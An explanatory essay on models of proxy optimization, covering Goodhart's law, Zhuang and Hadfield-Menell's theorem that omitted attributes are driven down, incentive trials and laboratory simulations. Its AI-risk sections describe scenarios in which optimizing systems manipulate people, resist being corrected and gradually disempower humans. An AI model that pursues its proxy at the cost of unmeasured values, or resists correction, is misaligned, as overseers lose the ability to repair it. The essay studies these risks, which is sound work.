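# Formal and simulation models of how optimizing a proxy degrades unmeasured values

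## The claim that the models try to make precise

A proxy is a measurable objective that people or machines optimize in place of what people value. Schools work to raise test scores because nobody can measure education directly, and universities count citations because nobody can measure good research. Proxies make decisions possible, but they can become less reliable when people optimize them. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control. Later writers shortened this to what is now called Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The American psychologist Donald Campbell made the same point about schools in 1976. He wrote that achievement tests may be good indicators under normal teaching, but that when the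 scores become the goal of teaching, the tests stop being good indicators and also distort the teaching.

Some researchers who study AI risk have built a much larger claim on this weakness. They fear that AI systems will pursue measurable targets so effectively, and in so many parts of society, that whatever the targets leave out will gradually be lost. This could happen without AI systems rebelling, and perhaps without any single disaster. The claim is hard to judge when it is stated only informally, so computer scientists, economists and philosophers have tried to restate parts of it as theorems, simulations and experiments.

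### A school with a target

The basic terms come from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), which proves that, under certain conditions, optimizing an incomplete proxy eventually leaves people arbitrarily worse off. A school can serve as an example to explain these terms.

Suppose a primary school has 25 teaching hours a week. The parents value how well the children read and calculate, which a test measures, and how curious they are about everything else, which no test measures. True utility is a function that scores states of the world by everything the people concerned value, and the features it depends on are called attributes. Here it is the sum of two attributes, the level of reading and arithmetic and the level of curiosity. Each level equals the square root of the weekly hours the school spends on it, so each further hour adds less than the one before.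 The proxy is the test score, which equals the level of reading and arithmetic, so curiosity is an omitted attribute. The feasible set, meaning the states of the world that limited resources allow, contains every pair of levels that the school can reach with 25 hours a week. Each level has a lower bound of zero.

Now the authorities start to judge the school by its scores, and it moves step by step down this table.

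| Hours on reading and arithmetic | Hours on everything else | Idle hours | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| 9 | 16 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| 16 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

At first the target helps, because the school puts its five idle hours into reading and arithmetic, and true utility rises from 6 to 7. After that, every extra hour for the test comes out of the time for everything else. True utility rises slightly, to about 7.07, when the school splits the week equally, and then it falls. In the bottom row the school has its best scores, but the parents have less of what they value than they had before the target existed. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses the term "proxy failure" for a fall in true utility that comes from optimizing the proxy.

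How far the school moves through the rows depends on optimization pressure, which is how hard or how far someone optimizes the proxy. A head teacher who looks at the scores once a year may stop at the second row and do only good, while one whose job depends on the scores may go further. The argument matters for AI in particular because a target that was harmless, or even useful, under weak optimization can be harmful under strong optimization, although nobody has changed the target.

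### Three ways for a proxy to be wrong

Omission is only one of the faults a proxy can have. Neth separates it from two others.

A proxy can include every attribute but weigh them wrongly. If true utility is αx + βy and nobody knows the weights α and β, an official may settle for the plain sum x + y. In Britain, when the number of GCSE examinations that pupils passed at grade C became a measure of a school, schools concentrated on the pupils at the border between C and D. The measure gave full weight to an improvement from D to C but none to an improvement from F to E, which might matter just as much to the child.

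A proxy can also have no value of its own but correlate with something valuable. Suppose an inspector notices that children in good schools borrow many library books, and begins to judge schools by the number of loans. A school can then raise its count by sending every child home with six books that nobody opens. Goodhart's original remark was about this fault. It concerned statistical regularities, which are correlations, and these held only while people behaved as they did before anyone acted on them.

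The three faults need different repairs. If someone can measure curiosity, the school can add it to its target, which repairs the omission. Correcting wrong weights requires better knowledge of what people would trade for what. Neither repair is enough for a mere correlation, because the school can break the link between loans and reading however carefully the inspector counts and weighs the loans. Real proxies often have several faults at once. The invented school is already idealized because it treats the test score as if it were the skill, whereas parents do not value the score in itself, and a school that drills exam technique can raise it without teaching anyone to read better. Neth concedes that a model of omission does not directly cover the other two faults, but defends it because people usually leave things out when they cannot measure them. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing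 Variants of Goodhart's Law*, instead sort the cases into four groups by the mechanism that makes optimization go wrong.

### Christiano: easily measured goals win

The best-known informal version of the claim is *What failure looks like*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019). Christiano thought a slower failure was more probable than the usual picture of an AI catastrophe, in which a malicious system takes its makers by surprise. In his first example, someone who wants a voter called Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants requires understanding the problem, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded, and trial and error depends on such a measurement. The same contrast holds between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between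 raising people's reported satisfaction and helping them live well.

Measurable goals already have an advantage in offices and markets over goals that are hard to measure. Christiano expects machine learning to increase that advantage, because a learning system can search through far more strategies than any human organization, but needs a measurable result to search for. He predicts that people will direct these systems with proxies, which will then diverge from the goals they stand for. In his account, companies will increasingly profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces will reduce complaints by suppressing them.

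The essay differs from an ordinary complaint about targets because it describes how correcting them eventually stops working. Christiano grants that people will notice such problems, improve the proxies and forbid the worst abuses, and that this will work "for a while". But as the whole system grows more complex, repairing the proxies becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning, and people hand that job to trial and error as well, again with some measurable goal. In the end, the systems that pursue the simple goals oppose large repairs. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared this to an employer delegating all the work to 100 billion employees, after which almost everyone who does anything in the world would be against rolling the change back.

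The claim depends mostly on the step about repairs. Goodhart's law alone implies only that targets will be bad, and people replace bad targets all the time. In the late 1940s George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for a large class of optimization problems, and used it to plan his own diet. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up and ate sensibly. The errors did no harm because they were obvious to him and he didn't have to follow the plan.

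Christiano's essay barely explains why the errors of a whole society would be any different. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, proposed five mechanisms to fill that gap. Three of them can delay a repair. A company or police department that is alone in giving up a harmful system falls behind its rivals. People who profit from the system lobby for it, as Facebook did in 2019 when it spent $17 million on lobbying in the United States while regulators considered new rules. People may also sincerely disagree about whether anything is wrong, since they will be richer for a time. Clarke uses the other two mechanisms to explain how the loss could become permanent: society can no longer run without the systems, and the systems resist being changed. The mechanisms are plausible, and Clarke gives precedents for them, but neither essay estimates how strong they are.

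In most of Christiano's examples, the proxy only correlates with what people value. Reported crime, for example, is not part of what people value about safety. A theorem about omitted attributes therefore covers only part of his story.

### Kulveit and colleagues: institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start instead by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason they give is that people steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions depend on people's labour and thought, which makes them attend to human needs even when nobody is steering. They think the second reason matters more and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen institutions without this dependence.

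In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of gross domestic product for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. Firms need people to make things and to buy them. States need taxpayers, soldiers, and officials who might refuse an order. A belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to disappear along with their community. If AI does the work, generates the profits that are taxed, guards the state and spreads the ideas, then firms, states and beliefs all depend less on people at the same time. Competition drives the change, because a firm or country that insists on human workers and human decisions falls behind.

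Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the state to check the economy would leave people more exposed to the state. If a government taxed the profits of AI and shared them out, citizens would depend for income on a state that no longer depended on their taxes. They compare this with rentier states, which draw their income from oil or similar sources and tend to be less responsive to citizens because they do not need their taxes. The comparison gives the argument some historical support, but rentier states still have human soldiers and officials, so it doesn't show what happens when a state stops depending on people altogether.

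The result would be gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation. It could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues count it as a great loss even if living standards never fell, so they in effect treat human influence as an attribute of true utility in its own right. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a sceptical commentary, raises the objection that handing control to aligned AI could be a very good outcome, given how selfish and incompetent people can be.

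Economic growth and tax revenue worked tolerably well as proxies for human welfare because welfare was an input to them. A government that wanted revenue, for example, had to educate its workers. When AI replaces that input, the proxies stop correlating with welfare. This can happen without anyone optimizing harder, whereas Christiano attributes most of the damage to stronger optimization. Kulveit and colleagues include his mechanism as a separate step, arguing that where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems will pursue those rewards more effectively. But a model in which only optimization pressure changes omits the more original half of their argument. Representing that half requires a model of delegation, in which people hand over to AI tasks and decisions they would otherwise carry out themselves.

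### What a theorem, a simulation or an experiment can establish

Such accounts face two objections. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson replied to Christiano that the problem he describes is the ordinary one of hiring someone whose knowledge and actions one cannot fully observe, and that economists have not found it to get worse with smarter agents. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticized a book that predicts sudden extinction, arguing that its theory explains any data after the fact and predicts none in advance. That criticism is also a fair challenge to a story in which decline is compatible with rising wealth and falling crime figures.

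Formal work can only partly meet these objections, and how far depends on the kind of work. A theorem shows what follows from assumptions. Given the square roots, the 25 hours and the simple sum, the parents in the example must end up with 5, and anyone can check it. The arithmetic doesn't show whether any actual school resembles this one, but it lets a reader find the assumption on which the harm depends. If incurious children were also worse at learning to read, a school that dropped everything except test preparation would see its scores fall, so aiming for high scores would protect curiosity. Kulveit and colleagues believe that human welfare has been protected in this way until now. Neth stresses that, without more assumptions, theorems about the long run also don't show how soon the harm arrives.

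A simulation shows what stated rules produce. In an agent-based model, many individuals follow such rules, for instance about when to let a machine decide, and their interactions produce the overall pattern. A dynamical model uses equations to describe how a few aggregate quantities, such as human skill and the share of work that machines do, change over time. Either can show that certain rules are enough to produce a slow decline, and at what settings it begins, though other rules might produce none. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that the gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out public resistance. A modeller can add resistance to the equations and see when it prevails, but the answer will depend on how strong the resistance is assumed to be, which has to be based on evidence about real societies.

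Experiments can test the claim on a real system. Researchers can train a language model to win an audience's approval and count its false statements before and after. If the falsehoods increase, optimization has damaged something the target left out, by an amount the researchers can measure. If they do not, that counts against the claim, at least for that system and audience. But no laboratory can reproduce the stage at which a whole society tries to correct its proxies and fails. For evidence on that stage, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking quantities such as AI's share of gross domestic product, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the complexity of legislation. They admit that many of the institutions involved have no outside reference point for measuring how well they serve people.

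## Two models of ordinary institutions: workers with several tasks and laboratories judged by publications

Hanson replied to Christiano that hidden effort and hidden knowledge are ordinary problems of employment. The branch of economics he drew on has a model of almost exactly this situation. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out how an employer should pay for a job with several parts when she can measure only some of them. In *The natural selection of bad science* (2016), Smaldino and McElreath simulated laboratories that compete on the number of papers they publish. Neither work is about AI, but in both, a proxy degrades something that it leaves out. Evidence from schools, factories and journals shows how often this happens in practice.

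### A worker with two tasks

Economists call the employer the principal and the worker the agent. The principal sees only a noisy signal of the agent's effort, such as test scores, so she may tie pay to that signal. In the older models the agent had one task, and the main argument against strong performance pay was that it exposes a cautious worker to bad luck. Those models could not explain why so many employees receive a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the agent several tasks. One of their examples was the debate at the time over paying American teachers by test results. Opponents feared this would make teachers neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

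Let m be the effort that a teacher puts into whatever the test measures, and u the effort she puts into everything else. Her effort costs her C(m + u), which depends only on the total, so an hour is equally tiring whichever task it goes to. Up to some comfortable total she likes working and needs no bonus. Beyond it, each further hour costs her more than the one before. She receives a salary plus a bonus b for each unit of measured effort, and chooses m and u to make

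salary + b·m − C(m + u)

as large as possible. Suppose b is positive and she moves one hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one. Her total effort stays the same, so her cost does too, but her pay rises by b. She therefore gains from every such move and stops only when u is zero. If b is zero, she doesn't care how she divides her time and is willing to follow the head teacher's wishes.

Suppose the comfortable total is 18 hours a week, and her cost beyond it is half the square of the excess. As in the school example above, the value to parents is the sum of the square roots of the hours spent on each task. On a fixed salary she works 18 hours, the head asks for nine on each task, and the parents get 3 + 3 = 6. With a bonus of 7 per hour, she works until one more hour would cost her 7. She reaches that point at 25 hours and spends them all on the test, so the parents get only 5 even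 though she works seven more hours.

With these square roots, and ignoring the strain on the teacher, a bonus large enough to produce more than 36 hours of test preparation would be better than the fixed salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom rule this out in their main example, a builder who renovates a house. The owner can check whether the work finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worth nothing if the unmeasured part gets no attention, and prove that the best contract then contains no incentive pay, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk.

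The all-or-nothing response comes from the assumption that only total effort matters. In the general version, effort on one task can make the other task harder or easier. A simple cost function with this property is

C = ½(m² + u²) + k·m·u − a(m + u),

where a is the teacher's liking for work and k describes how the tasks interact. Her best choice is then m = a/(1 + k) + b/(1 − k²) and u = a/(1 + k) − k·b/(1 − k²). A bonus always raises m, but the sign of k decides what happens to u. The table uses k = ½ for tasks that compete and k = −½ for tasks that support each other, with a set so that a fixed salary produces ten hours of each.

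| Bonus | Measured effort | Unmeasured effort, tasks compete | Unmeasured effort, tasks support each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 14 | 8 | 12 |
| 6 | 18 | 6 | 14 |

Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus weighs these effects:

b = (V₁ − V₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r·σ²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

Here V₁ and V₂ are the marginal values to the principal of measured and unmeasured effort, r is the agent's risk aversion, σ² is the noise in the measurement, and the C terms are second derivatives of the cost. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the effort the unmeasured task loses for each unit the bonus adds to the measured task, and it equals k in the example. When the tasks compete with k = ½, the best bonus is zero if unmeasured effort is worth twice as much as measured effort at the margin. If it is worth more than that, the school should in theory penalize high scores. When the tasks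 support each other, the school should pay a larger bonus than if they did not interact.

The practical advice is to keep incentives weak where important work isn't measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this reasoning to explain why a magazine may pay a freelance writer by the word but its own reporters a fixed wage. In American fast-food chains, franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives. Franchisees also own the long-term value of their business, so they have a reason to protect it that a manager on commission would lack. Employers can also split the work, giving the measurable tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to another on a fixed wage.

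This remedy lowers optimization pressure without changing the proxy. It requires a principal who knows that the unmeasured work matters and an agent who will do some of it without a bonus. Most teachers probably would, but a machine that has learned everything it does from a score might not.

### Teachers in Kenya and India, factory workers in China

*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) describes a trial in western Kenya that directly tested the worry about teachers. A Dutch charity randomly picked 50 of 100 primary schools and offered prizes in them for two years. The prizes, such as suits and tea sets, were worth 21 to 43% of a teacher's monthly salary and went to schools whose pupils did best, or improved most, on the district exams. A pupil who missed the exam counted as having a very low score, so schools could not gain by leaving weak pupils out.

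By the second year, the prize schools were 0.22 standard deviations ahead on the formula that decided the prizes. (A gain of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the ranking to about the 59th percentile.) About two-thirds of the gain came from getting more pupils to sit the exam, and the rest from higher marks. On a separate exam that carried no prizes, the difference was close to zero. Teachers in the prize schools missed school about a fifth of the time, as often as teachers in the other schools, and set no more homework, but they held more exam preparation sessions. The lead on the formula disappeared after the prizes stopped.

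These results fit only half of the prediction. The teachers aimed narrowly at the formula, but Glewwe and colleagues did not find the harm to broader learning that they would have expected if the two kinds of effort competed. The teachers seem to have added some exam coaching without cutting back much on anything else. The estimates are also imprecise enough that the difference between the effects on the two exams could be due to chance.

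A larger trial in India contradicted the prediction. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports on 300 government schools in Andhra Pradesh. Teachers in 200 of them could earn bonuses, averaging about 3% of annual salary, for their pupils' progress in mathematics and language. After two years their pupils were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. They were also ahead in science and social studies, which carried no bonus, and they gained on questions that tested understanding as well as on routine ones. *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan, 2011) finds that pupils who spent all five years of primary school under the scheme with individual bonuses finished further ahead, by 0.54 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.35 in language.

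Muralidharan and Sundararaman give two reasons why a bonus might help in such schools. First, effort was so low that the benefit of raising it could outweigh the harm of misdirecting it. On a given day, a quarter of Indian teachers were absent and fewer than half were teaching. Second, in a school system built around exams, preparing for them may differ little from good teaching. The first reason can't explain why the two trials had different results, because Kenyan teachers were absent nearly as often. The second might, and so might the design of the Indian bonuses, which rewarded progress by pupils at every level. Glewwe and colleagues, commenting on the Indian results while that trial was still running, suggested that practice in exam technique could also have raised marks in the subjects without bonuses.

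The clearest support for the model comes from Chinese factories. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, a study of 126 workers, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) introduced a bonus for quantity and hired inspectors to check quality without the workers' knowledge. Workers with a flat base wage produced much more, and the quality of their work fell sharply. Among those whose base pay already depended on output, Hong and colleagues found a small rise in quantity and no effect on quality. These workers already had a reason to favour quantity, so the bonus probably changed less for them. In an earlier draft, Hong and colleagues remark that most previous studies had not found such a trade-off.

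The multitask model therefore implies that unmeasured work suffers when the tasks compete, not that it always suffers. A fair test has to establish in advance whether the tasks compete. Otherwise economists can attribute any fall in unmeasured work to competing tasks and any rise to tasks that support each other. The factory study comes closest to a fair test because it compares two groups for whom the theory predicts effects of different sizes.

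### Laboratories that inherit their methods

In the multitask model, damage occurs because a worker responds to rewards. Smaldino and McElreath asked whether science could deteriorate even if every scientist were honest and ignored rewards. Statisticians had warned researchers about poor methods for decades, with little effect. One participant summed up the problem as "Poor methods get results" at a 2015 British symposium on the reliability of biomedical research.

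Their agent-based model contains 100 laboratories. Each has a power, which is its chance of recognizing a true hypothesis as true, and an effort between 1 and 100. In the main runs, power stays at 0.8 and effort starts at 75. Each round has five steps, not counting replication.

1. A laboratory with effort e starts a study with probability 1 − 0.2·log₁₀(e), because careful work takes longer.
2. It picks a new hypothesis, which has a 10% chance of being true.
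3. It runs the test. A true hypothesis gives a positive result with probability 0.8. A false one gives a positive result, called a false positive, with probability 0.8/(1 + 0.2e), so effort reduces errors.
4. It publishes a positive result and drops a negative one.
5. When all the laboratories have had their turn, the program draws ten at random and closes the oldest. It then draws ten again and copies the one with the most publications to date. The new laboratory inherits its parent's effort, occasionally with a small random change.

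These rules are simple enough to show directly what a laboratory gains by being careless. The table gives one laboratory's average output over 100 rounds.

| Effort | Studies | False-positive rate | True findings published | False findings published | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5 | 5% | 5.0 | 2.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76.5 | 20% | 6.1 | 13.8 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 8.0 | 60.0 | 88% |

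The least careful laboratory publishes nearly nine times as many papers as the most careful one. It also publishes more true findings, because it runs more studies and its statistical power doesn't depend on effort. But its papers are less reliable, since only eight of the 68 report true findings and a reader can't tell which. Here the number of papers is the proxy and reliability is an omitted attribute.

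Smaldino and McElreath ran the simulation 50 times, for a million rounds each. Effort fell to a low level, while false positives and the share of false papers rose. Each laboratory kept the same effort throughout its existence, so effort fell because careless laboratories left more descendants, without any simulated scientist deciding to work less carefully. They compare this to the evolution of giraffes, whose necks grew longer over generations because longer-necked animals had more offspring, although no individual giraffe stretched its neck.

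They then added replication, in which a laboratory repeats a published study, under very favourable conditions. Journals accepted every replication, and a laboratory whose result failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained by publishing. Effort still collapsed. Fixing replications at 25% or even 50% of all studies slowed the decline but did not stop it. With enough replication, careful laboratories can do better on average than careless ones. But some careless laboratories escape detection by luck, and the luckiest have the longest publication lists of all. Because the program copies only the best of ten laboratories, these few matter more than the average.

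This result came from computer code that contained an error. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) describes a new version of the program, written from the published description without consulting the original code. The main finding, that effort declines, held, and the false-positive rate rose to 0.67, the value for the lowest possible effort. One graph did not match, because the original program had ignored each laboratory's own replication rate when choosing what to study. The published explanation of how replication evolves had therefore rested on a programming error for seven years. In the original version, laboratories that were free to change their replication rate slowly raised it from 1% to about 8%. In the corrected version, the rate climbed to nearly 100% and then fell again. Replications were at first the easier way to publish,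 even when done carelessly. But a new finding counted twice as much as a replication, so new studies earned more credit once effort had sunk so low that more than half of them gave a positive result.

As evidence from real science, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. Power is the chance that a study detects a real effect. It averaged 0.24 for small effects, so studies would miss about three in four of them. It showed no upward trend (R² = 0.00097), although a well-known 1962 paper had called for improvement.

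These data show convincingly that urging scientists to do better failed, but they are weak evidence for selection. The simulation produces a decline, whereas the historical series is flat. Also, power in the model means a laboratory's whole ability to find true effects, and it doesn't change in the central runs. Low statistical power could equally come from scientists who plan their careers deliberately. Eisner (2018), in *Reproducibility of science*, describes a model in which researchers who maximize their career success choose small studies with 10 to 40% power, and half of what they publish is wrong. Smaldino and McElreath think that selection and deliberate planning probably both contribute, and that the evidence can't settle how much each does.

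### What stops the decline

In the original simulation, effort brings a laboratory no advantage in publishing. *The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020) changes this by assuming that a laboratory that works harder on theory and reads more widely picks better hypotheses. The chance that its hypothesis is true rises from 1% at the lowest effort towards 25% at the highest.

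Effort now rose over time, and false positives fell close to the minimum that the methods allowed. When Stewart and Plotkin instead gave every laboratory the better hypotheses regardless of effort, effort collapsed as before. The results differ because, when good hypotheses take work, a careful laboratory that slackens a little starts to pick worse ones. It still tests them fairly strictly, so it gets fewer positive results and publishes less. A very careless laboratory avoids this loss because it declares nearly everything true. The model therefore has two stable outcomes, and a field's starting point determines which one it reaches. Replication alone did not prevent bad science, but in one case where better theory was not enough either, adding replication at a rate of 10% changed the outcome from bad science to good.

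This laboratory case corresponds to that of a teacher whose two tasks support each other. In both models, pursuing the proxy protects the unmeasured quality if that quality helps produce what the proxy measures. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar claim about economies that have needed healthy and educated workers.

Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens tested reforms in *Open science and modified funding lotteries* (2019). In their model, laboratories needed grants to pay for their studies, while hiring still rewarded the number of publications. Awarding grants purely at random slowed the decline in rigor, but rigor eventually fell just as far. Publishing negative results helped substantially only when they counted almost as much as positive ones, and peer review helped substantially only when it caught nearly every error. Somewhat weaker peer review improved the published literature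 but left laboratories as careless as before, because it kept some errors out of print without changing which methods spread.

Awarding grants for rigour worked much better, especially when grants were small and laboratories had to keep applying. The funder did not need high standards, since a lottery that excluded only laboratories with a false-positive rate above 30% cut the share of false findings by about 60% in many of the cases tested. But the funder must be able to measure roughly how often each laboratory is wrong, which publication counts leave out. Smaldino and colleagues concede that judging rigour in practice is difficult and costly. The reform also benefits from an assumption absent from the 2016 version, that careful laboratories work as fast as careless ones.

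### Incentive and selection

An incentive works by changing the choices of people who understand it. In Kenya, the gain on the formula used to award prizes grew from 0.13 standard deviations in the first year to 0.22 in the second, after teachers had seen how the scheme worked. Selection needs only that methods differ, affect who succeeds, and pass from one laboratory to the next. It is usually slower, because one generation of researchers has to replace another, and good intentions do not stop it. An employer can remove a bonus on her own authority, but changing what hiring committees reward requires many institutions to act together, and those that move first are often at a disadvantage.

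The distinction matters for the larger claims about AI because they use both mechanisms. Christiano's learning systems respond to a measured reward. Clarke argues that a company falls behind its rivals if it alone gives up a harmful system. This is selection, and it would operate even if every manager wanted to behave well.

Critics who call this ordinary are right about the mechanisms, since both operate without AI and none of the field evidence involves machines. The multitask model also supports Hanson because its principal foresees the distortion and weakens the incentive before harm occurs. The laboratory model supports him less, because nobody in it designs the system or monitors the result, and effort falls to the lowest level the rules permit.

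Real science does not seem to have deteriorated as much as the simulated science. *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals* discusses a study in which Jager and Leek examined 5,322 p-values from the abstracts of medical papers and estimated that 14% of the significant results might be false. Critics have questioned their method, but the estimate is far below the 88% that the simulation's rules imply at the lowest effort. Smaldino and McElreath note that their model omits some restraints, such as committees that read a candidate's work and the esteem of colleagues. If ordinary institutions contain both the mechanism and restraints on it, anyone who expects AI to make the damage much worse has to explain which restraints it would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues' explanation is that institutions will stop depending on people.

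Testing a selection model is harder than testing an incentive. A charity can offer prizes to 50 schools and compare them with 50 others, but nobody can assign scientific disciplines to different hiring rules for several generations. Most of the testing so far has been done in simulation, where a second programmer found the coding error and Stewart and Plotkin found an assumption that reverses the outcome. Some parts of the model can be observed directly. Biologists whom the French research agency CNRS hired in 2013 had on average 22 publications, compared with 12.5 for those hired in 2005, so competition on publication counts has probably increased. Evidence is still missing on whether laboratories with weaker methods place more of their students in permanent jobs, and whether those students keep the methods they learned.

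## The theorem that omitted attributes are driven down

Holmstrom and Milgrom had to assume how burdensome a teacher finds effort, and Smaldino and McElreath had to fix the rules by which laboratories copy one another. Nobody can specify a future AI system in that detail, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume almost nothing about the machine except that it drives its proxy as high as resources allow. From this and a few assumptions about resources and values, they derive that the attributes the proxy omits are driven down.

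The idea is older than the theorem. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that a system whose objective covers only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which may be very bad if people care about one of them. He compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. The word "often" leaves open when this happens and how bad it can get. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell submitted their paper to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, the reviewer who summarized the referees' reports valued it for turning accepted lore into mathematics.

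### A person, a robot and a budget

The model has one person and one robot. The person cares about L attributes of the world, so a state of the world is a list of L numbers, one per attribute. Only the robot can change the state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make five assumptions.

- True utility, U, is continuous, and it rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same.
- Resources allow only states with C(s) ≤ 0. One can read C as the cost of a state minus the available budget. C is continuous too, and it also rises with every attribute.
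- Each attribute i has a lower bound bᵢ. The feasible set contains the states that respect both the budget and the lower bounds.
- The proxy depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. It is continuous and rises with each of those J attributes.
- The robot moves the world gradually through feasible states, and the proxy approaches the highest value that any feasible state allows. If there is no highest value, the proxy grows without limit.

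Only the last assumption concerns the robot. The robot's speed and route don't matter. It isn't trying to harm the person, but its only connection to true utility is the proxy.

The assumption about C is more restrictive than it looks. It makes all the attributes compete for one budget, so any attribute can use whatever another gives up. This excludes the teacher whose two tasks support each other, because doing more of one task can lower her total cost. In his dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Hadfield-Menell attributes the whole result to incompleteness and shared resources. A referee of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper complained that readers might overlook how much the result depends on the assumptions that utility and cost always rise.

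### Theorem 1: every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound

By Theorem 1, if the state of the world converges, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound in the final state. The proof is by contradiction, and Neth explains its steps.

1. Suppose that some omitted attribute k is still above its lower bound in the final state.
2. Lower k by an amount so small that it stays above the bound. Since C rises with every attribute, the cost falls and part of the budget becomes free.
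3. Use the free budget to raise j, one of the attributes in the proxy. Because C is continuous, there is some small increase in j that the free budget can pay for, so the new state is feasible.
4. The proxy doesn't depend on k, so lowering k left it unchanged. Raising j increased it. The new state therefore has a higher proxy than the final state.
5. But the robot brings the proxy to its highest feasible value, so no feasible state can have a higher proxy than the final one. The supposition in step 1 must be false.

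The argument holds however small the gain in the proxy, so a robot that optimizes completely will give up a large amount of an omitted attribute for a negligible improvement in its score. Under these assumptions, the effect that Russell said occurs "often" always occurs.

The proof of Theorem 1 doesn't use true utility, so the theorem alone doesn't show that anyone is worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the outcome isn't necessarily suboptimal. Neth gives an example with two attributes, x and y, in which the budget is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. The robot drives x to its lower bound, but the person would have made the same choice, because a unit of y uses as much of the budget as a unit of x and adds twice as much utility.

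Because true utility does not appear in Theorem 1, the theorem also covers a proxy that merely correlates with something valuable, as Neth points out. The library loans in the earlier example are such a proxy. If only reading matters, and loans and reading both take up school time, a school that maximizes loans will end with as little reading as possible.

### A recommendation system with four attributes

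Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a company that ranks content for its users. True utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and community well-being is extremely hard. The designers choose revenue and engagement quality for the proxy, which is here taken to be their sum.

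Because the levels are squared, raising an attribute uses more of the budget the higher it already is. Raising it from 1 to 2 uses 3 units, while raising it from 5 to 6 uses 11. The best state therefore spreads the budget evenly, with each attribute at 5 and a total of 20.

Suppose the company starts with a chronological ranking, under which revenue and engagement quality are each at 2, and diversity and well-being are each at 6. Suppose also that the robot treats the two measured attributes alike and the two omitted ones alike, and that no attribute can fall below zero.

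| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Budget used | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 80 | 4 | 16 |
| Budget exhausted | 3.74 | 6 | 100 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best state | 5 | 5 | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| Beyond the best state | 6.40 | 3 | 100 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| Final state | 7.07 | 0 | 100 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

In Imbue's podcast interview *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT*, Hadfield-Menell describes the same two phases as in the school example. The robot first uses up idle resources and then takes from the omitted attributes. In the second phase, the omitted attributes lose more and more for each unit the proxy gains. Between the last two rows, diversity and well-being together lose 6 units, while the proxy gains only 1.3.

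Hadfield-Menell suggests chief executives' pay as a human example. Companies began tying this pay to share prices, largely in the 1980s, because many executives had given share prices too little attention. The change worked, but he thinks that pursuing share prices so far may have caused some of the harm companies now do to others.

Measuring more attributes reduces the loss. If the proxy is the sum of the attributes it includes, the final total is 10 with one attribute in the proxy, 14.1 with two and 17.3 with three, so omitting a single attribute still lowers the total by 2.7 from the possible 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted all six possible pairs of attributes, and true utility eventually fell below its starting level for every pair. That decline depends on a good starting point, since a company that began with a total of 12 would still be better off at 14.1.

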